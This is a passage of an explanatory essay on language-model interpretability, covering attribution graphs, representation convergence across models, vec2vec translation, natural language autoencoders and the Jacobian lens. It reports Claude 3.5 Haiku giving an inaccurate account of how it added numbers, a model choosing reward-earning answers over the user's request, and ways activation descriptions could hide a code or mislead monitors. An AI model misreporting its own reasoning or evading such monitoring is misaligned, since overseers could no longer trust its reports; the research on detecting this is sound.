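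When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After an opening about a bot named Claude, for example, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". In the poem they examined in detail, the change had an effect only when they made it at the line break.

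This is good evidence against the idea that the model picks each word only to fit the words just before it, but it doesn't show that the model always plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they studied, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their tool failed to detect one.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The features that stand in for the model's neurons are also imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with the best set of features, without corrections, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only 50% of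 cases, excluding the tokens that were easiest to predict.

The most serious gap for the question of grammar is that the method holds attention fixed, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues think a crucial step in the antonym example, between the antonym features and those for "large", works by changing where the model's attention goes. The graph therefore leaves out part of how an operation combines with its word, which a grammar would have to explain.

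### Rules that rely on tables

Rules and stored facts can work together, as they do when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and retrieves the fact that such a sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation describes the method children learn at school, which it didn't use.

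The second path relies on a small table, which covers 55 pairs of final digits if order doesn't matter, compared with 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The model also uses this table outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature for 6 and 9 helped it predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which a memorised list of citations would not have produced.

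Testing models on unfamiliar combinations is the best way to tell a rule from a collection of tricks, and models pass many such tests. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, "N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG". Separate paths led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials in the right positions. Zhou's vectors also worked with names and foods that had not been used to calculate them.

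But the rules seldom work alone. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, one path to "basketball" started from features for Jordan, and another started from the word "sport" and promoted sports in general. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is a similar shortcut. On a familiar question, the shortcut and the two-step route give the same answer, so a correct answer isn't enough to tell which contributed more.

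The evidence therefore favours a mixture, in which general operations route information and many stored facts supply the content. Separate tricks would not easily explain why the same operation works on so much new content, and a compact set of rules could not contain the capital of every state. The small addition network is an exception because one rule covers its whole task, and weight decay removed the answers it had memorised. A language model can't discard its stored facts in the same way, because text about the world contains many facts that follow from no rule.

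These operations resemble Montague's rules, which derive the meaning of a sentence from its parts but do little to exclude nonsense. Zhou's addresses depend on the order of the facts and would presumably work just as well if the facts were nonsensical. The operations are not yet a semantic grammar as Wolfram describes it, because his rules determine which kinds of meaning can go together, for example that objects can move.

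The Dallas experiment gives one hint of a restriction on kinds. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Texas with places that are not American states. The model could still name the corresponding capital, but in some cases the researchers had to make the new features stronger than they did for California. They suggest that these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism. If other operations also work more easily with some kinds of thing than with others, a model's semantic grammar would be a matter of degree. An elephant would fit "travelled" better than a theory does, but there would be no sharp cutoff between what can travel and what can't.

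## Whether different models arrive at the same structure

If a model's structure comes from language, or from the world that people write about, separately trained models should share it, and one general account could cover them all, whereas each model would need its own account if the structure is an accident of training. Even the most rule-like mechanisms vary between models. For example, Zhou's vectors for stepping from one fact to the next worked far more often in a Qwen model than in a Llama model.

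### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of shared structure, that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and captions are like shadows of the same reality, so a model of pictures and a model of text should become more alike as each captures more of that reality.

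They give three reasons to expect this. First, the more tasks a network does, the fewer internal arrangements will work for it. Many arrangements would let it tell dogs from cats, but far fewer would also let it tell breeds apart and describe the scene. Second, if there is a best arrangement, large networks are more likely than small ones to be able to form it. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep a large network from using its spare capacity for an elaborate arrangement of its own.

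These arguments make some convergence plausible, but "fewer" arrangements could still mean very many. The appeal to simplicity fits the small addition network, where weight decay removed the memorised answers, but it fits Wolfram's rule arrays badly, because random mutation usually found a tangled solution instead of the simple one. Huh and colleagues also prove that certain idealised learners would converge exactly, but the proof assumes that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. They accept that this isn't true of real pictures and texts, and it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

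### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can compare two models by checking which items have activations that are close together in each model. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the two lists of numbers may differ in length and the seventh entry in one has no particular connection to the seventh in the other.

Suppose we have 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, we find the ten other pictures whose activations in the vision model are closest to its own. We then find the ten captions closest to the lighthouse's caption in the language model. If four of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the lighthouse scores 0.4. The average over all 1,024 pictures is the score for the two models. Identical arrangements would score 1, and unrelated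 ones would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

With this measure, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, and they leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that some of the mismatch comes from details that short captions omit. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

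Other evidence doesn't depend on comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers have joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion, and the combined network still worked well. Other researchers found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in several separately trained vision models.

### Taking size out of the score

Some measures compare the whole arrangement at once. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), subtracts each model's average activation from all its activations, then makes a table of the dot products between every pair. It treats the two models' tables as two long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them.

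*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this score can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Long lists of random numbers, treated as vectors, are nearly at right angles to each other. In a wide model, each activation can therefore have a large product with itself and relatively small products with the others. The table of products then has large numbers down its diagonal, and any two such tables look alike. For random activations of length *d* and *n* items, the expected score is about *d*/(*d* + *n*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for activations of 256 numbers and 0.8 for activations of 4,096.

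This problem is worse for deeper models, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of layer pairs that could match by chance rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure what luck alone can produce. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Shuffling destroys any real match but leaves the models' width and depth unchanged. After a few hundred shuffles, they take the score τ that only about 5% of the results exceed, and rescale the original score *s*:

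corrected score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

Any score below the threshold τ counts as zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. Their corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the small model scores higher after correction.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, because the chance level for neighbours depends on the number of items, not the width of the model. All 204 pairs still agreed more than expected by chance on both kinds of measure. The correction therefore leaves some global agreement in place and mainly removes evidence that this agreement grows as models improve.

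The models also agreed on which items were close, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. Under this hypothesis, models converge on local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the platonic one, since models with identical arrangements must also have identical neighbourhoods.

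### Whether the correction removes too much

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction can make a real trend disappear. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that really matches best. If the chance score grows faster with model size than the match does, the corrected score falls. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). The trend kept its direction when the researchers chose the layers in advance, either in the middle or at the end.

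One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA whose chance score averages zero at every layer, and the correlation between its scores and ability still dropped from 0.65 to about zero. It is therefore unsettled whether the global arrangement converges.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for global structure by connecting all the items in each of two models with the shortest possible set of links, then comparing the links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result.

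They also show how two models can give an item the same neighbours at different distances. In an idealised case, two models with different training goals learn the same relations on different scales. A squared distance *D* in one model becomes 2(1 − *e*^(−*D*/2*t*)) in the other, where *t* is a setting used in training. If *t* is 0.5, items at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 in the first model are at 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96 in the second. Every item keeps its neighbours because the order is the same, but the larger distances are squeezed together. This is a proof about a simple model of learning, and several of the paper's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

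### What happens with fifteen million pictures

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other vehicle, and two models can agree on it because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection. Models could then reasonably disagree, with a vision model choosing a car in the same pose and a language model choosing a caption about the same make of car. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

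Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, so part of the fall in the score comes from the change of scale. The score stayed level when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, which is a much coarser test. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Vision and language models seem to form the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

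The trend for stronger language models to match the vision model better also weakened, and it disappeared with a million items and ten neighbours. Even with the original 1,024 items, recent language models fell short of the trend when the researchers measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly followed it when the tests were closer to text prediction.

Agreement among language models matters more for a grammar of meaning, and the results for it are much stronger. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked captions of the same kind of thing by similarity. Rankings from different model families correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. All the captions described pictures, so the study provides little evidence about how the models arrange arguments, jokes or promises.

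### Translating without a dictionary

Similarity scores only measure how alike two models are. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to use this similarity to translate between different models' text embeddings. A text embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage, and the numbers from different models have no obvious relation.

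Their program, vec2vec, was trained on a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, and the two sets had no passages in common. It learned to convert each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's own format. A second network was trained to distinguish the translations from real embeddings, and vec2vec was trained to make that difficult. Translating an embedding into the other model's format and back also had to return the original, and passages that were similar before translation had to be equally similar after it. When the researchers dropped any one of these requirements, the results were close to random.

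The test was to translate new embeddings and check whether the closest of 8,192 real ones came from the same passage. Between GTR and Granite, two models built on different networks, the closest one did 99% of the time in both directions. Without translation, embeddings from these two models were practically unrelated. Across all twenty pairings of five models, the rate was between 82% and 100%. Six of those pairings are weak evidence, because their models were all built on BERT and their embeddings could be matched almost perfectly without translation.

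On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, the method's match between GTR and another model, E5, was right only 1% of the time. Its translations into CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, were right at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

Even so, this is the most convincing evidence that separately trained models share structure. Here the relations between passages were irregular enough to identify each passage, so this case avoids one objection to finding meaning in relations alone, that the same relations can fit more than one set of things. But embedding models are trained to place similar passages close together, so some overlap in which passages they place close together is to be expected. Jha and colleagues limit their own hypothesis to networks with the same training goal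 and kind of input.

### One model and several languages

Comparing languages is another way to test whether structure belongs to meaning or to wording. Lindsey and colleagues, whose antonym experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku also worked in French and Chinese, gave the model paragraphs and their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 300 features were active for the English version and 300 for the French, with 100 in common, the share would be 100 out of 500, or 20%.

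The first and last layers mostly used features specific to one language, as one would expect where the model reads and writes particular words. The middle layers had many more features shared between languages. Sharing also seemed to increase with model size. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the gain was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The company has not published the number of weights in either model, so the comparison can't show how quickly sharing increases with size. English also kept an advantage, because the shared features led more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

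This is encouraging for a semantic grammar, which would be of little use if every language needed its own. However, a single network does not discover the same structure independently in each language. It saves space by using one feature for "small" and "petit", and its training text includes translations that connect the two. Separate networks would be a better test. Huh and colleagues cite one case in which an encoder (the part that turns text into activations) trained on English worked with a decoder trained on French. That method describes each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts, so it needed some matched examples, unlike vec2vec.

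### What agreement proves

Companies train most language models on much the same web pages, and the models may agree for that reason alone. Koepke and colleagues consider even the broad agreement between pictures and text "expected from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and that a design's success can depend on how well it suits the available hardware. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the material used for the comparison also matters, because an activation depends on the input as well as the model.

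To separate these causes, researchers could train models on collections with no documents, translations or quotations in common, and then try to translate between the models. If that worked, the shared structure might still come from how people write rather than from the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar activations don't establish a single underlying reality, since models can share correlations without representing the same thing. This objection weakens the platonic hypothesis more than Wolfram's claim, which is about language. Regularities in how people write would be enough to support his claim, as long as they did not come from particular documents.

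Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. A network's last step can undo a stretching of its activations, so two networks can give the same answers with different distances between their activations. Shi and colleagues prove that in a very simple kind of network, under an idealised form of ordinary training, the random starting weights determine how the activations are stretched, and that more data does not remove the resulting difference, though weight decay does. Some differences between models are therefore accidents of training that don't affect what the models do, and a general account could ignore them. The low overlap between sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points may be partly accidental in this way, since the autoencoders described the same model.

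Shared structure may also be unreadable to people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on the same distinction even if people had no concept for it. They also mention an opposing hypothesis that features shared by many networks are the most likely to match activity in human brains. The translation experiment supports neither view, because vec2vec can find the same passage in two models' embeddings, but its shared space also consists of unlabelled numbers.

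## How much of a model's inner activity can be put into words

Researchers can also translate a model's activations into English. Anthropic published two methods for this in 2026, neither of which starts by splitting an activation into neurons or dictionary items. One writes a short text about an activation. The other lists single words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, next or later on.

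### A description that has to lead back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the rebuilder, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages and calculates an activation from them. Nobody knows what the correct description would be, so the training program judges a description by how close the rebuilt activation **ĥ** comes to the original **h**:

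loss = average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²

The rebuilder learns by small corrections to its weights, as in ordinary training. The describer writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the ones that led the rebuilder to better copies.

At first the describer produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text, with an emphasis on what a language model would need to predict the next word. They trained the describer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the rebuilder to do the reverse. They measured the result like this:

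variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A rebuilder that always gave the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start on summaries reached 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score is based on squared distances, so at 0.7 the typical error is still about 55% as long as the typical distance from the mean.

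The loss does not require the descriptions to be in readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions readable. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies do not seem to rely much on a hidden code.

### From rabbit to mouse

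Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned a rhyme before writing its line, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same opening to test the descriptions. The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They made a second version of the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the rebuilder. They then subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other, which removes any errors the two share, and added the scaled difference to the model's activation at the line break.

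The model now wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may only have promoted that word. In another experiment, which avoided this problem, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's internal state, odd numbers became much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description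 captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The weaker reading seems safer, especially since the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface.

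### The right dynasty and the wrong king

The description of the rhyme also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Such inventions are common. For example, when a text is about a historical dynasty, the describer may name a king of that dynasty whom the text doesn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in descriptions against the original texts. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting irrelevant ones.

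This may explain why the descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. If a description names the wrong king from the right dynasty, the rebuilder can still infer that the text is about that dynasty and get much closer to the right activation, so training penalizes the mistake only lightly. The activation may also lack the exact name, and the describer may supply one because it has learned to write specific, fluent prose. But the differences were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

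Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings with other methods. It adds that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, where invented details are easy to catch.

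Training can reduce made-up claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 short rounds at the end of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate. But when they used the judge from the start, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, and such descriptions are seldom false but tell the reader little.

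### What a good copy shows

A high score for variance explained means that a description contains enough information to find roughly the right activation. Šekrst and Geld call this identification, as opposed to explanation. The easiest way to identify an activation would be to quote the text that produced it. The rebuilder is a copy of the model's early layers, so it could then repeat the calculation, and nobody would have learned how the model interpreted the text. The describer does quote some phrases, but the length limit prevents it from copying long texts.

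Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar conflict between rebuilding activations and explaining them. During long training runs on the open model Qwen3-8B, the rebuilt activations kept improving. The descriptions improved at first, but then became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem the model was solving, and less useful for working out when a book was written.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand a description correctly. If the describer always swapped "rewarded" and "penalised", and the rebuilder swapped them back, the score would stay the same but the descriptions would mislead every reader. The paper also cites a describer that researchers had first trained on implausible claims. It scored nearly as well as a standard one, although a judge found only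 about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

In Denamganaï's own experiments, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of fluent alternatives that each had one or two claims altered. A score of 0% means the evidence helped no more than a randomly assigned description, and 100% means a perfect choice. When the evidence was descriptions of the activations, the model scored 12% for conversations with a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. When it was the conversation itself, the model scored 92% to 100%. Yet the descriptions could be used to identify fairly well which conversation an activation came from. The method captures themes better than details, which makes this test difficult for it because the false accounts differ from the true one mostly in details. But someone checking what a model is doing may need those details.

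Descriptions can also leave out information that matters. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

A description may also contain things that the activation does not, because the describer is itself a language model and can fill in details from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model whose training texts included an invented study from Oxford. Its describer sometimes named the study, though the describer's own training texts never mentioned it. But the describer had started as a copy of that model, so the name could have come from the activation, the describer's weights, or both.

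There is some evidence that describers respond to the vectors they are given. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave them vectors that no text had produced, made by arithmetic such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In four open models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the description of the third word alone never mentioned the answer, the description of the combined vector named it 77% to 82% of the time. If a describer only free-associated from familiar words, its descriptions would be unlikely to reflect the subtraction.

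### Words a model is ready to use

The other method, the Jacobian lens, does not use a describer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Shone and Dunlap later used it to translate what neurons add to the stream. The logit lens, which Miller and Neo used, applies the final scoring step early. It works poorly in early layers, partly because later layers may move information to different directions before the model uses it.

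The Jacobian lens corrects for such movement. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the final stream, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over many positions in a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers, **J**, for each layer, and the lens is

word scores = **W** × (**J** × **h**)

where **W** is the model's own table for turning the final stream into scores. (The real lens also rescales the stream before applying **W**.)

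Suppose a stream has only two entries, and the final step uses the second entry as the score for "spider". A middle layer has stored the concept in the first entry, so the activation is (3, 0), and later layers will copy the first entry into the second. The logit lens applies the final step directly to (3, 0), so "spider" gets a score of 0. But increasing the first entry by 0.1 would increase both final entries by 0.1, so **J** turns (3, 0) into (3, 3), and "spider" gets a score of 3.

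A change in one text may have effects specific to that text, but averaging over many texts leaves a general tendency to use a word at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens also showed the result of each step of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, first 21, then 42, then 49.

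### A small share with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these word directions can express. They usually allow at most 25 directions, about the number that are active at once in the middle layers. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

The J-space had far more influence than its size suggests. The researchers built a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about it, and split the vector into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. In one test, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to swap in a different answer. Swapping the J-space component put the new answer among the model's top five choices 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the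 rest of the vector, even with the change scaled to the same size.

This is a reason not to treat variance as a measure of importance. If 7% of a vector can control what a model reports, the 20% to 40% of variance that a natural language autoencoder fails to explain could contain something decisive. It could also be mostly noise, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them. People can report this information and reason with it. The J-space is similarly limited and widely used. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model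 then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses other information about the language for routine writing.

The comparison has limits. Signals in the brain can circulate, while a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also did not find clearly separate specialised processors, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find several close similarities but also discuss where they end. For a general account of language models, the division of labour matters more than the name because it suggests that some information is in a common format that many operations can read.

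The lens is an approximation. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It finds little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is none or because the lens misses it. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and combines the tables with weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also filters out spurious words and traces effects backwards with a better method, taken from another variant, the R-lens. In Anthropic's tests, it found the hidden steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by building directions for longer expressions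 and comparing them with the activation.

### Sixty per cent or ten?

Natural language autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, while the J-space covers at most 10%. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. The autoencoder's rebuilder can use the patterns it has learned in activations, so a few words about a sonnet may let it fill in the line length, the old-fashioned spelling and much else. The J-space figure includes only the variance along the directions for a handful of words.

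Neither figure measures how much of a model's activity people could put into words. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of equal length, it breaks the lines in the right places, but no number appears in the lens unless someone asks how long a line is. A person could easily state the length in either case, but when the model is only breaking lines, it uses the length in a format that the lens does not read. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the sparse autoencoder items outside the J-space were mostly about low-level syntax and bookkeeping, which people can often describe even if the model cannot report it. The rest may include patterns that Pierucci and colleagues would call xeno-representations, but being outside the J-space is not evidence that a pattern is beyond human concepts.

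### Why readable states are not a grammar

The lens produces a list of words but does not show how they are related. It could produce the same three words for "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice". Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight", and acknowledge that a model may organise its concepts under a richer grammar that their lens cannot detect.

A natural language autoencoder can write a sentence about who loves whom. But its describer writes English whatever activation it receives, so the subject and object in the sentence may not correspond to separate parts of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal how representations combine or which algorithms a model uses. The word arithmetic of Blasi Núñez and colleagues comes closer to showing how representations combine, because adding and subtracting activations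 changes the description predictably. It does not show whether the model performs this arithmetic itself, or which combinations the model would treat as nonsense.

Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence of combination from either method. They replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", which changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Several operations can therefore use the same representation. Across sixteen such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The lens identifies the inputs to these operations, but researchers still need circuits to find out how the operations work.

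Descriptions could help researchers find rules if they used them to design experiments. For example, researchers could take the description for "Alice loves Bob", swap the two names, and use the rebuilder to turn the edit into a change in activation. If the same change also reversed who loves whom for other people, and who chases whom for cats and dogs, they would have found a rule about roles. If every sentence needed its own change, the descriptions would be another large body of text whose regularities nobody has written down.

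## Whether the structure can be derived from the statistics of language

Researchers found the circle of weekdays and the map of place names by looking inside trained models. A stronger general account would predict such structures from the training text before anyone looked. Theorists can now do this for a few kinds of concept, and most of these theorists start from a table of how often words occur near each other.

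### Word vectors as a compressed table

The program word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns word vectors by training them to distinguish real pairs of words from fake ones. A real pair consists of a word and one of its neighbours in a text. For each real pair, the program makes *k* fake ones by replacing the neighbour with a random word. It adjusts the vectors so that real pairs have high dot products and fake pairs have low ones.

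Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this training aims at. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "ski" as the word in 1,000 of them and "snow" as the neighbour in 2,000. If words mixed at random, the two would meet in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. In fact they meet in 40. With one fake pair per real one, the program sees this combination about 40 times as a real pair and twice as a fake, so the odds that it is real are 20 to 1. The program calculates these odds by raising *e* to the dot product, so the ideal dot product is log 20, or about 3. In general,

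word · neighbour = log [P(word, neighbour) / (P(word) × P(neighbour))] − log *k*

The first term on the right is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive for words that appear together more often than expected by chance and negative for words that appear together less often. In effect, word2vec compresses a large table of PMI values into short vectors whose products approximate the values in the table. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough. In Levy and Goldberg's test on Wikipedia, with *k* = 1, word2vec's training objective was 31% off its best possible value with vectors of 100 numbers and 7% off with vectors of 1,000.

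The table also explains the arithmetic with "king" and "queen". "Henry" is more common near "king", "Elizabeth" is more common near "queen", and words such as "walks" are about equally common near both. The ratio of how common a word is near "king" to how common it is near "queen" is similar to its ratio for "man" and "woman". If the two ratios were identical for every neighbour, the rows of the table would satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly, because logarithms turn ratios into differences. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves a result of this kind with explicit terms for the errors.

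In real text the ratios match only roughly, and the compression adds errors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explain why these errors need not ruin the analogies. They model a text as a topic that drifts slowly through a space, where a word becomes more likely as the topic moves in the direction of its vector. In this model, the dot product of two word vectors is roughly proportional to their PMI. On Wikipedia, this approximation had an average error of 17%. But the vector for "king" minus "queen" has only a few hundred unknowns and must fit 68,430 equations, one per word, so random errors largely cancel. For vectors of 300 numbers, their theory predicts that this reduces the relative error about fifteenfold.

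This argument assumes that word vectors spread about equally in all directions. Arora and colleagues found that the narrowest spread in their vectors was about a third of the average, which they considered close enough. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, disagree, because a few directions in the PMI table account for far more of the variation than others do. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, each of which independently affects which words it occurs with. If half of all words have each attribute, then

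PMI = constant + γ₁*a*₁*b*₁ + γ₂*a*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *a* is 1 if the word has the attribute and −1 if it does not, *b* is the same for its neighbour, and γ is the attribute's strength. Vectors with the entries √γ × *a* reproduce the sum, apart from the constant. If being male has strength 0.25 and being royal has strength 1, "king" is (0.5, 1), "queen" is (−0.5, 1), "man" is (0.5, −1) and "woman" is (−0.5, −1), so the analogy is exact.

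This also explains why analogies still work after researchers delete all co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". Many other words are royal or feminine, and they preserve the pattern. The attributes resemble the markers that Katz and Fodor attached to words, but they make combinations of words more or less likely instead of forbidding them. However, the theory does not supply the list of attributes, and real attributes are rarely independent.

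### Why next-token prediction favours directions

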